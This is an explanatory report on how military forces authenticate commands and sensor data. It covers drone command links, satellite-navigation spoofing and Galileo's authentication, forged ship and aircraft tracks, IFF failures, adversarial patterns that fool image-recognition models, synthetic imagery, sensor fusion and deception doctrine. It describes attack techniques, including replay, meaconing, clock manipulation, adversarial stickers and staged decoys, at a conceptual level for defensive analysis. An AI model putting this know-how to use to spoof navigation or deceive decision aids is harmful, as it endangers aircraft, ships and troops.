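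An authentication tag also can't recover a command that never arrives. In another of their experiments, which used a commercial Nokia core network, a second device on that network sent traffic to the drone's port, and 12 of 210 commands failed to arrive. When the device bounced its traffic off equipment near the core, 34 of 209 commands were lost. The connection stayed up in both cases.

### Messages between drones

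Drones that share airspace also need to authenticate one another's messages. In *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, Sabet (2026) studied civilian drones that broadcast their positions and intentions and negotiate which one gives way. She tested the radios on six aircraft, then simulated much denser traffic, injecting false messages with authentication on and off.

| Attack and density | Invalid messages rejected with authentication on | Invalid messages accepted with authentication off |
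|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, 50 drones per km² | 166,744 | 163,874 |
| Replay, 50 drones per km² | 161,082 | 159,170 |
| Mixed faults, 150 drones per km² | 5,168,205 | 5,349,010 |

With authentication on, the drones accepted no invalid messages. A working check should reject every message from forgers who lack the key, so the result without authentication is more useful. In those runs, about 5.7 million false messages across the three tests reached the software that decides which drone gives way. The totals differ slightly within each row because they come from separate runs. The experiment did not include an attacker with a valid key.

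Sabet also measured how often messages arrived too late to use. With severe interference, about 76 per cent missed her 250-millisecond limit even at the lowest density. Those messages could be genuine, so a stricter freshness limit blocks more replays but also rejects more real orders on a poor link.

### Captured radios and stolen keys

All these checks work only if the enemy doesn't have the key. PX4 stores the key in a file on the drone's memory card, and anyone who recovers the card from a wreck can read the file. If a whole fleet shares one key, that person can command every other drone in the fleet. With a separate key for each drone, the recovered key would work only for the one that crashed.

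If every pair of units in a force of 100 shares a different key, the force has to make and deliver 4,950 keys. With signatures it needs only 100 private keys, one for each unit, and the public keys don't have to be secret. But each unit has to know that a public key really belongs to division headquarters. Usually a central authority confirms this by signing a certificate, and cancels the certificate if the private key is stolen. A unit under radio silence may not hear of the cancellation, and would then keep accepting orders signed with the stolen key.

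Replacing shared keys is also awkward. PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable, so no attacker can change it by radio, but somebody has to connect to every drone. ArduPilot's software sends the key to the vehicle unencrypted, and its documentation tells users to do this over a secure link. Link 16 has messages for delivering new keys over the air, which is much faster for a force spread over hundreds of kilometres. The delivery must not depend only on a key that every member shares, or a captured terminal would receive the new key too.

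### Authenticated commands that do harm

An enemy who takes over the control station doesn't need to steal the key, because the station will sign whatever he sends. So will a disgruntled operator. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), Amorim, Taylor and colleagues examine three ways to harm a drone using commands that the protocol allows:

- Setting several flight-control values that are each within their permitted range but make the drone unstable in combination. PX4 allows a maximum pitch rate of up to 1,800 degrees per second, but with two related settings high, 221 was enough to cause a crash.
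- Opening the parachute while the drone is climbing.
- Sending the wrong number of waypoints, so that leftovers from an earlier mission take effect later.

Their defence is a program on the drone that checks each command against written rules before the autopilot receives it, so the drone may refuse a command even if its tag is valid. The rules can cover the order of messages, the values in them and the state of the aircraft. For example, the program accepts a command to deploy the parachute only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum height and not gaining altitude.

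The checker is useless if an attacker can bypass it, for instance by breaking into the drone's network software and sending commands directly to the autopilot. The researchers therefore used seL4, a small operating-system core, to separate the network software from the autopilot and the checker. seL4 has a mathematical proof that its partitions cannot interfere with one another.

The checker caught all three attacks in simulation. The average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 for PX4, and each setup needed about 45 megabytes more memory. The checker added about 0.25 milliseconds of the delay in each case, and the separation added the rest. In *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested the checker without the separation and measured an increase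 of less than 0.04 milliseconds.

Detecting all three attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had written rules for exactly those attacks. Rules are also hard to write correctly. The earlier paper's text requires the drone to be above the minimum height before the parachute opens, but its formal rule requires the drone to be at or below that height. Software that enforced the formal rule would forbid opening the parachute at a safe height.

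Strict rules can also block a good decision. The researchers acknowledge that a skilled pilot might open the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash. The same rules would allow an order to fly to the wrong side of the river. To catch that order, the checker would need information about the mission's purpose and a way to judge commands against it.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Most of today's digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a division headquarters' private key from its public key and sign orders in its name. Shared-key tags are much less exposed, since the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key, such as MAVLink's, would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. But if a force delivers its shared keys using older public-key encryption, an attacker with a quantum computer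 could break that encryption and obtain the keys.

An enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, but a forged signature works only while somebody still trusts the old key. Armed forces therefore have to replace their signatures before anyone can forge them. Equipment that checks its software updates with a key built into the hardware may be the hardest to convert, because changing the key can require replacing the hardware.

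The main American standard for post-quantum signatures, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. A headquarters can easily attach an ML-DSA signature to a written order, but a Link 16 time slot holds at most 840 bits. Even the shortest ML-DSA signature would need 24 slots, while the older type fits in one. Designers can avoid sending so much data with every message by using the long signature once, when two stations agree on a shared key, and protecting later messages with short tags.

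In 2022 the US National Security Agency said it expected national security systems to complete the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2035. NIST, the American standards agency, published ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard, in August 2024, and in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also set 2035 as its target. During the changeover, a receiver that still accepts older signatures remains vulnerable to forged ones, even if headquarters has already switched.

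## Forged position, identity and image data

The brigade's drone can sign its report that it is near the river crossing, but it calculates its position from satellite signals. If an enemy has falsified those signals, the drone signs a wrong position. Ships, aircraft and cameras also send data to a command post, and an enemy can interfere with that data before it is signed.

### False satellite signals

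The European Space Agency's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) explains that a receiver needs a navigation message and a ranging measurement from each satellite. The message includes the satellite's orbit and the time, and the ranging measurement is the time the signal took to arrive. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a very small error in arrival time moves the calculated position a long way.

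Spoofing means transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. In meaconing, the attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) contrasts both with jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals. Jamming makes the blue dot disappear from a phone's map. Spoofing is more dangerous for a command post because the dot still appears, but in the wrong place, and nothing looks broken. The European Commission (2025) reported that users, including civil aviation, were getting position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

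Armed forces have encrypted satellite navigation signals that outsiders can't generate. But merchant ships, airliners and many drones use civil signals, whose format is public, and armed forces also include the positions these craft report in their operational picture.

### Sending the tag first and the key later

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now authenticates its civil navigation message. It could not use an ordinary message authentication code, because every receiver would need the secret key. Signing each message would take too much room, because a common type of signature would fill 512 of the 600 bits that the authentication field carries per satellite every 30 seconds.

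Galileo instead sends a short tag first and discloses the key afterwards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, set out the method. The operators start with a secret random key and apply a hash function to it again and again, so that

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

until they reach a root key, K₀. They sign the root key and disclose the others in the opposite order from the one in which they made them. Anyone who receives K₆ can hash it and confirm that the result is K₅, but nobody can work backwards from K₅ to K₆.

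| 30-second block | What the satellite sends | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Navigation data | Stores the data |
| 2 | A tag for that data, made with a key still secret | Stores the tag |
| 3 | The key | Hashes the key back to the signed root, recomputes the tag and compares |

A forger in block 2 would have to guess the tag. The receiver requires at least 40 bits of it to match, so a single guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of succeeding.

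Once the key is public, anybody can use it to make a valid tag, so the receiver must check that the tag arrived before the satellites disclosed the key. It compares its own clock with the time in the signal and stops if they differ by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds. A slower version, for receivers with less accurate clocks, discloses the key five minutes later than the standard version does.

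Galileo's navigation message authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered EU trucks and buses have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, and that Romania requires authenticated Galileo positioning in new patrol vessels. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes the service's protection as below governmental needs and permits relying on it alone only for purposes that don't affect human safety. Defence users have a separate encrypted service with restricted access.

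### Why a rebroadcast signal still passes

OSNMA authenticates the navigation data but not the ranging measurement. A meaconed signal, which an attacker has captured and rebroadcast, still contains Galileo's data and tags, so it passes every cryptographic check even though its arrival time is wrong. If the attacker captures the whole signal with one antenna, the receiver computes the position of that antenna. Crosara, Ardizzon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Spoofing Attack and Countermeasure in Satellite Navigation Systems*, note that more advanced attackers can choose the false position by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount. The clock check doesn't prevent either attack, because it allows an error of 30 seconds and a delay of ten microseconds is enough to add three kilometres to a range.

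A second Galileo service will protect the ranging measurement by encrypting part of the signal, so that an attacker can't generate a copy in advance. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast it for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to fix their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at an event where the authorities were deliberately transmitting false signals. Validation is due in 2027. Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watch This Space* that an attacker could still delay the encrypted signal. They tried instead to recognise the transmitter by the slight distortions its hardware adds. They trained a model on messages from a collection of 1.7 million sent by Iridium communications satellites, then replayed recorded messages through their own radio. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the model accepted 12 per cent of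 the replays and rejected 12 per cent of the genuine messages. That is accurate enough to prompt a warning, but a unit that used the model to discard messages would soon turn it off because it would lose too many genuine ones.

Wang and colleagues attacked the clock check by shifting both the receiver's clock and the satellite signals, so that the two agreed but were both wrong. Two commercial receivers and two software receivers accepted the false positions as authenticated. The attack works because the check only compares the two times and does not establish whether either is correct. It requires a receiver that takes its starting time from an insecure source, such as an unprotected internet time server. A receiver with a trustworthy clock would have rejected the signals.

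Jamming can also cause genuine signals to fail authentication. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) presents a Finnish field study in which researchers recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia, near a conflict zone. Their receiver kept tracking the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them even though nobody was spoofing. Software that treats every failure as a forgery would therefore discard genuine positions when an enemy used a jammer.

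### Ships and aircraft that report themselves

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do the same through ADS-B. Both systems exist to prevent collisions, so their designers wanted every nearby receiver to understand the messages and left out authentication. An ADS-B message is 112 bits long, with 56 for content, which leaves no space for a signature. In *CABBA*, Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues (2023) propose adding authentication tags whose keys are released later, much as Galileo does. They expect a standard to take at least five to ten years, and old equipment would keep flying long after that.

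*A Limited Demonstration of ADS-B Security* (Burfeind, Bowman and colleagues, 2019) describes US Air Force flights in September 2019 by a training jet with a single programmable transmitter under its fuselage. In one test, the jet broadcast its own position and those of seven invented aircraft spread across the sky. In another, it broadcast the position of a second, imaginary aircraft, transmitted a false path under its own identity, then flew to meet the imaginary aircraft and took over its identity.

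The public tracking website FlightRadar24 showed only the false tracks. Another, ADSBExchange, also showed the jet's true position, which it calculated from the times at which several ground stations received the signal from the jet's ordinary transponder. This technique, multilateration, ignores the position given in the message.

An AIS track can be false because the ship's satellite receiver was fooled, or because somebody typed an invented voyage into the data stream from a shore station. The second method needs no ship or radio. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found many such tracks. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reported that they involved over 100 warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States since August 2020. One track showed an American warship passing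 through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. Bergman told a radio programme carried by KENW (2021) that a real transit would almost certainly have led to a major confrontation.

Comparing shore and satellite data exposed the fakes. According to Engadget, the false positions all came from receivers on shore, while satellites that listen for the same broadcasts picked up the ships in their real positions. In June 2021, a false track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate heading towards the Russian base at Sevastopol. USNI News compared the track with harbour webcams, which showed both ships in port at Odesa.

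Captains near those phantom ships would not have seen them, because nobody had transmitted anything. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) makes this point about some invented sailing boats, and adds that tracking websites pass their data on to other providers and to subscription services for monitoring the sea. A forgery of this kind therefore mainly misleads people and software that buy the data, and a decision aid is likely to get its data that way.

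More recent cases mostly involve real ships with false satellite positions. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the shipping-data company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day around the Gulf. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. Two days earlier, the Front Eagle's reported position had been on land in Iran. However, the Emirati energy ministry blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement, and interference has not been proven to be the cause. In September 2026, ESA still described jamming and spoofing as daily events in many regions, including Europe.

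### Friends that do not answer

Military aircraft authenticate their identity with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which Britain's Royal Air Force developed in the Second World War. A radar site transmits a challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. Modern versions encrypt the exchange, so it works like the printed authentication table but is faster and needs no person at either end.

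A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, be switched off or hold yesterday's codes, or the aircraft may be a civilian one that never had any codes. Suppose that of 1,000 aircraft crossing an area, 990 are friendly and ten are hostile, that 2 per cent of friendly transponders fail and that no enemy can reply. About 20 friendly aircraft and ten hostile ones will then be silent, so two out of three silent aircraft are friendly. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever an air force has far more aircraft flying than its opponent.

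Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the display used by the battery's crew showed an unidentified object descending fast and almost straight towards them. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried its identity electronically, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

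The board found several causes, none involving enemy action. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit.

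Missiles have no transponder, so the missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's label. Once the computer had mislabelled the Tornado, the IFF check could have cleared it only if equipment on both sides had worked. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the crew's self-defence rules allowed them to fire, and a crew that waits may not survive if the target really is an anti-radiation missile.

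### Decoys, patterns and synthetic pictures

An enemy can deceive analysts by altering the scene being photographed, by interfering with how software reads the picture, or by tampering with the collection where analysts find it. Each method needs a different defence.

| Attack | Is the photograph genuine? | Does it fool a person? | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, such as an inflatable tank | Yes | Often | Heat, radar or days of observation |
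| Pattern that misleads a recognition model | Yes | Usually not | A person looking at the picture |
| Synthetic picture slipped into the collection | No | Often | A signature from the camera, or another satellite's picture |

Decoys are the oldest of these and a regular part of planned military deception. A camera records an inflatable tank accurately, so authenticating the camera does not expose the decoy. A person and a recognition model may both mistake it for a real tank, but it has no warm engine and leaves no tracks unless someone makes them.

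To make a misleading pattern, an attacker uses a computer to search for shapes that cause a recognition model to mislabel an image, then prints them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, which a driver would still have recognised, and photographed it from different distances and angles. Their model classified it as a speed limit sign in every picture from the stationary tests. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, the attack worked in 84.8 per cent of the frames they checked.

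Those researchers attacked a model they had trained and could inspect. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the systems in commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against one function of certain systems, but they generally worked less well against others, and overall success was much lower than earlier work had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars' systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach. A military system that tracks a vehicle over many frames may gain some of the same protection. Neither experiment used military vehicles or cameras looking down from the air, so the percentages can't be applied to a drone searching for tanks.

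The third attack is to forge images, which requires no physical decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, compares it with using dummy tanks, since an army could produce pictures of rocket launchers at places it chooses. Meier also imagines an attacker who breaks into the supply chain for commercial satellite images and adds synthetic ones. The opponent cannot check them, so it underestimates the force in some area, attacks, and suffers heavy losses. Meier gives no real case of this, but researchers have generated satellite views of Scotland from map data, and a 2025 model can generate them for anywhere in the world or add a road or building to an existing image.

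People are poor at spotting such images. Meier cites one experiment in which participants misjudged 38.7 per cent of a mixture of real and synthetic photographs, and another in which 1,276 participants were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. The participants were not imagery analysts, who might do better on terrain they know. Meier also wrote in March 2025 that convincing realism was still hard to achieve beyond simple portraits, and that generated vehicles often had the wrong number of axles. Generators have improved since, so counting axles is not a reliable way to detect fakes.

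Meier suggests that an army could flood an open-source channel with synthetic pictures to hide one genuine photograph that reveals its air defences. The opponent would need software to sort the pictures, and that software could then be targeted with misleading patterns.

### Finding the feed that disagrees

Fusion means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture, and it can expose a bad feed. Suppose that the brigade has three reports of how far east of the command post its drone is:

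| Source | Reported distance | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's satellite receiver | 6.2 km | 0.01 km |
| Drone's motion sensors | 4.1 km | 0.2 km |
| Brigade's radar | 4.0 km | 0.1 km |

The software takes each pair, divides the gap between the two reports by the error it would expect, and flags a pair if the answer is above about 3:

score = gap ÷ √(error₁² + error₂²)

The motion sensors and the radar score 0.4 against each other, so they agree. The satellite receiver scores about 10 against the motion sensors and 22 against the radar, so the software drops its report and combines the other two into an estimate of 4.02 km. With only two reports, the software could have detected a conflict but not identified which report was wrong.

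The order of these steps matters because fusion software usually gives more weight to reports with a smaller stated error. The spoofed receiver still reported ten-metre accuracy, so averaging all three reports this way before testing them would have given 6.17 km, almost exactly the false position.

An attacker can stay under the detection threshold by moving the false position a few metres at a time. Motion sensors drift, and many drones correct them with satellite fixes. If a drone makes these corrections while an attacker is spoofing the satellite signal, the motion sensors gradually take on the same error and stop being an independent check.

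### Three feeds with one source

The comparison works only if the feeds can't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the brigade has no motion-sensor data but does have the drone's satellite position, its radio broadcast to nearby aircraft and the symbol on the operator's map. All three put the drone at 6.2 km because they come from the same receiver. The radar still puts it at 4.0 km, so a majority vote discards the only correct report.

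If two independent feeds are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, both are wrong together in about 1 of every 10,000 cases. If both take their position from one receiver that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 1 of every 100 cases, and adding more displays of the same position doesn't change that. Analysts have the same problem when several human sources all heard a story from one person.

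A sensor that doesn't use satellites for position may still use them to set its clock, and this dependency is harder to notice. If false satellite signals put every radar's clock four seconds out, their reports will match, but all will give the wrong time for an aircraft's position. At 250 metres a second, the aircraft travels a kilometre in those four seconds. Multilateration, which exposed the Air Force's false tracks by comparing signal arrival times, is far more sensitive to clock errors. If its stations set their clocks by satellite, an error of about a microsecond in one clock can misplace a transmitter by hundreds of metres.

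Authentication can have the same weakness. Galileo's key check needs a trustworthy clock, and Ngamboé and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to authenticate ADS-B messages using time from the aircraft's own GPS receiver. An enemy who controlled the satellite time such an aircraft received could undermine both its position data and the check on its messages.

A command post can reduce this risk by recording where each feed gets its position and time, and by counting feeds that share a source as one source. It also needs some sensors that can work for a while without satellites, such as a radar with its own atomic clock, to provide an independent check like the one that exposed NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

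## Military deception through genuine channels

A radar and a satellite camera that share no equipment can still produce matching but misleading evidence if an enemy stages a false scene in front of both. The enemy doesn't need to break into a network or forge a message, because the other side's sensors and sources accurately report what was staged.

On the night of 5 January 2025, Ukrainians at a command post at Pokrovsk needed to know whether Russian troops had taken a trench that their own men were due to occupy the next day. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recounts how he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker, with what looked like a prisoner, to check the trench, which confirmed that the Russians held it.

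The Russians had intercepted the call correctly. It came from a Ukrainian radio, nobody had altered it, and it was only seconds old. Maurin was not posing as a Russian station, which would have been imitative deception, so no Russian authentication table could have exposed him.

### Planning backwards from the enemy's decision

The U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-13.4, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), describes how American planners build a deception. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, a list of manuals last updated in July 2024, includes no later edition. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) follows much the same method.

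A deception in this sense must make the enemy act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver, not just change what he believes. The target is the commander with the authority to decide whether to act. His sensors and intelligence staff are usually conduits, the manual's term for the paths by which information reaches him, and news media and public sources can be too.

The enemy sees something, draws a conclusion and acts on it. Planners work through those steps in reverse. If an enemy wanted to delay the brigade at the river, his plan might look like this:

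1. **Do:** the brigade's commander keeps his column on the near bank until noon.
2. **Think:** he believes that a tank battalion is covering the crossing.
3. **See:** the brigade's drone detects warm engines among the trees, its radio operators hear a tank battalion's traffic, and a villager tells an allied army's informant about tanks.

The planners then tie these items together in a deception story, written to read like the target's own intelligence estimate. They also study each conduit to learn how long it takes, how much the commander trusts it and who might change the information on the way. Suppose the column is due to leave at 4 a.m. If the villager's account takes six hours to reach the brigade and the commander needs two more to change his plan, the villager has to see the tanks by 8 p.m.

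Any evidence that contradicts the deception story, such as a road with no fuel trucks behind the supposed tanks, can ruin it. Planners therefore hide or explain away such evidence and use as few false items as they can, since the enemy might disprove any of them.

### Doubt and false certainty

Some deceptions increase the enemy's doubt, and others make him sure of something false. A commander with one reserve and two crossings to guard might think an attack in the north is 60 per cent likely. If a deceiver lowers that estimate to 50, the commander may split his reserve or wait. If the deceiver raises it to 95 and then attacks in the south, the whole reserve will be in the wrong place.

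The U.S. Army manual recommends creating doubt in cautious, indecisive commanders and false certainty in strong-minded ones who accept risk. False certainty, which leaves the enemy "especially certain and very wrong", is harder to plan because the deceiver has to know what the enemy already believes and how the enemy's intelligence system works.

Creating doubt about whether targets are real can take little effort. During the war with Iran in March 2026, videos of an inflatable Iranian tank spread widely, with claims that Iran had bought such dummies from China or had 900,000 of them. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) explains that the footage was an AI fake. Social media users also speculated that a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, though SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation.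 An analyst who took such claims seriously would have to wonder whether each destroyed target had been real, even if Iran had used no decoys.

Magruder's principle is that strengthening a belief the enemy already holds is usually easier than changing it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War who had to delay George McClellan's larger army on its way to Richmond. McClellan already overestimated the force he faced, and Magruder encouraged that mistake. The manual attributes the principle to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they think.

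It would also apply to a perfectly logical commander. Suppose some staged evidence is three times as likely to appear before a northern attack as before a southern one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the commander should multiply his odds by three:

new odds of a northern attack = old odds × 3

Suppose a deception gives a commander evidence that he considers three times as likely if the enemy plans to attack in the north as if it plans to attack in the south. If he already thought a northern attack 80 per cent likely (4 to 1), he now thinks it 92 per cent likely (12 to 1). If he had thought it 20 per cent likely, the same evidence raises his estimate only to 43 per cent, and he still expects the attack in the south. Software that starts from an estimate of the enemy's probable plan can be misled in the same way.

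### The army that was going to land at Calais

Before the invasion of France in 1944, the Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers expected a landing in the Pas de Calais, where the crossing was shorter and Allied aircraft could protect it better. The Allies chose Normandy and built a deception plan, Fortitude South, around what the Germans already believed.

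The plan was to keep German forces near Calais even after the Normandy landing had begun. To do this, the Allies had to convince the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that a larger force was waiting in south-east England. They presented the First US Army Group, nominally under General George Patton, as that force. It combined real formations with invented ones. A companion plan used an imaginary army in Scotland to threaten Norway.

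| What reached the Germans | Did it come from the named sender? | Was it unaltered and current? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double agents' reports | Yes, from agents the Germans trusted | Yes | True details supported a false conclusion |
| The army group's radio traffic | An Allied station sent it, but some of the units it named did not exist | Yes | No |
| Photographs of landing craft | Yes, from German aircraft | Yes | The pictures were accurate, but many of the craft were dummies |
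| Reports of bombing around Calais | Yes, from German forces there | Yes | Yes |

The table omits authority because none of this material contained an order to the Germans. The bombing reports passed every test, since Allied aircraft were attacking the area. The Germans could have verified each report and still been wrong about where the invasion would come.

The double agents mattered most. The British had caught all the known German agents in Britain and, according to the manual, held back from using them against Germany until the invasion. The best known was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to run 27 sub-agents, all invented. Early on 6 June his British controllers let him warn the Germans that the invasion was under way. The warning came too late to help them, but it made him look reliable. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and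 that the main attack would come at Calais.

The Germans could use the cipher they had given Pujol to check that a message came from him, but they could not check that he was working for them. They kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much his message contributed. The Germans already expected an attack near Calais, so nobody can know how long they would have kept those forces there without it. The dummy craft probably mattered less, since few German aircraft got through to photograph them.

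The Allies could also check the deception's progress through Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted German messages, which showed, for example, that German troops were staying in Norway.

### Looking for signs of staging

Analysts trying to detect a deception need to know how the enemy normally operates and how he has deceived people before. The manual's appendix on counterdeception suggests examining his activity under five headings that the Army also uses to hide its own units. For the tanks across the river, the brigade's analysts might ask:

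- **Signature:** do the vehicles give off everything a real tank would, including heat that changes as engines start and stop?
- **Association:** where are the fuel trucks and recovery vehicles that normally accompany a tank battalion?
- **Profile:** does the whole unit move, rest and use its radios as such units usually do?
- **Contrast:** what has changed from the enemy's normal pattern?
- **Exposure:** why are the vehicles easy to see now, and were they hidden earlier?

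The staff also need to ask which of their channels the enemy could control. The enemy can transmit on frequencies they monitor and park dummy vehicles where a villager will see them. It would find it harder to stage a convoy of fuel trucks for a satellite whose schedule it doesn't know.

If the staff suspect a deception, they can form a group to work out what the enemy would want the brigade to do, what the commander would have to believe to do it, and what else the enemy would have to show the commander. The group then directs sensors to look for those further signs. If the analysts confirm the deception, they go back through earlier reports to find decisions it may have affected. The commander can ignore the deception, expose it publicly, attack the equipment behind it, or pretend to believe it and then do something the enemy doesn't expect.

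Too much suspicion is also dangerous. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium with officers carrying plans to attack Belgium and the Netherlands. They tried to burn the papers but failed. By the manual's account, the Belgians thought the plans were a deception because no one would be so careless with real ones. In 1973 Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before attacking Israel. One source had given the Israelis several dates for war that passed without an attack, and nobody believed him when he gave the correct one. A rule to dismiss easy finds, or sources who have been wrong before, would have rejected accurate intelligence in these cases.

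An army can also fall for its own deception. The manual makes staff officers responsible for keeping their own side's false material out of the commander's intelligence. This may be harder with a decision aid that collects public reports automatically. Planners restrict a deception plan to a few people and deliver it by hand, so the aid may have no record that a convincing report of friendly movements is false.

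### When software reads the evidence

In the manual's terms, a filter is any point in a conduit that combines, summarises or slants information on its way to the commander. A decision aid fits that description. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which targets take priority, even though commanders keep formal authority. Maurin goes further, treating the whole automated chain from sensor to decision as the target of deception.

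Software may be easier to deceive than human staff because an enemy can study how it responds. A recognition model that nobody updates will usually give the same answer to the same picture, so an enemy who obtains a copy can test decoys until one works, then use it against every unit with the same model. Suppose twenty headquarters each have a 10 per cent chance of believing a decoy. If they judge independently, about two will believe it, and the others can object. If all twenty rely on one model, the average is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they all believe the decoy at once. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this loss of diversity "algorithmic monoculture". Human staffs who share training and intelligence also make the same mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller than this example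 suggests.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that AI would help the side that is hiding, because an army has complete data on its own forces while its enemy must work from partial and possibly false data. They imagined "fog of war machines", programs that would arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor software could make sense of them. They also pointed out that fusion software relies on approximations and assumptions, which an enemy might exploit. Their assessment of the software is seven years old, but a deceiver still knows the truth about his own forces, however good the other side's analysis becomes.

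Speed also helps the deceiver. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes how detection often leads to immediate attack in the fast targeting systems of America's adversaries. That leaves little time to notice signs of deception, such as missing fuel trucks.

Software can compare far more sources than an analyst can. Jones's principle, named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime intelligence, is that deception gets harder as the target gains more ways to check the real situation. A deceiver with an 80 per cent chance of fooling each sensor has only a 33 per cent chance of fooling five that fail independently. Software could run all five checks on every vehicle it detects. But the principle also means that if a deceiver does control all five channels, each one makes the deception more convincing. Software that counts agreement between sources as evidence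 would then report the false picture with high confidence.

Software might also detect gradual changes that people miss. In February 1942 three large German warships escaped from Brest through the Channel while German stations jammed British radar. The Germans had been jamming it at the same time every day, and the British operators had come to blame the weather. A program comparing the interference with older records might have raised an alarm, but one that kept updating its baseline from recent data could have missed the change, as the operators did.

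The battlefield evidence is inconclusive. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, acknowledges that he saw people react to his radio call and is only proposing that automated classifiers could be affected. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a decoy it has seen before.

His best-documented case is the cost of shooting down Russian decoy drones. Russia sends these unarmed drones alongside armed ones, with a reflector that makes them look similar on radar, and media reports put the decoys at half of some swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, so a defender who fires a $500,000 missile at one spends more than fifty times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. The decoys work whether a person or a program reads the radar, because a defender who is unsure which drones are armed can't risk letting one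 through.

### What special operations leaders reported in August 2026

In August 2026 Admiral Bradley told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He cited AI hoaxes at his headquarters. Tucker reported that these were jokes by Bradley's own staff that outsiders probably could not have recognised. The hoaxes show how convincing the fakes are, but an enemy would also have to get one to the right person at the right moment.

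An unnamed US counter-intelligence official said that AI had "made deception scalable" and that every source would become increasingly suspect. The official gave no example of a commander making a wrong decision because of such deception.

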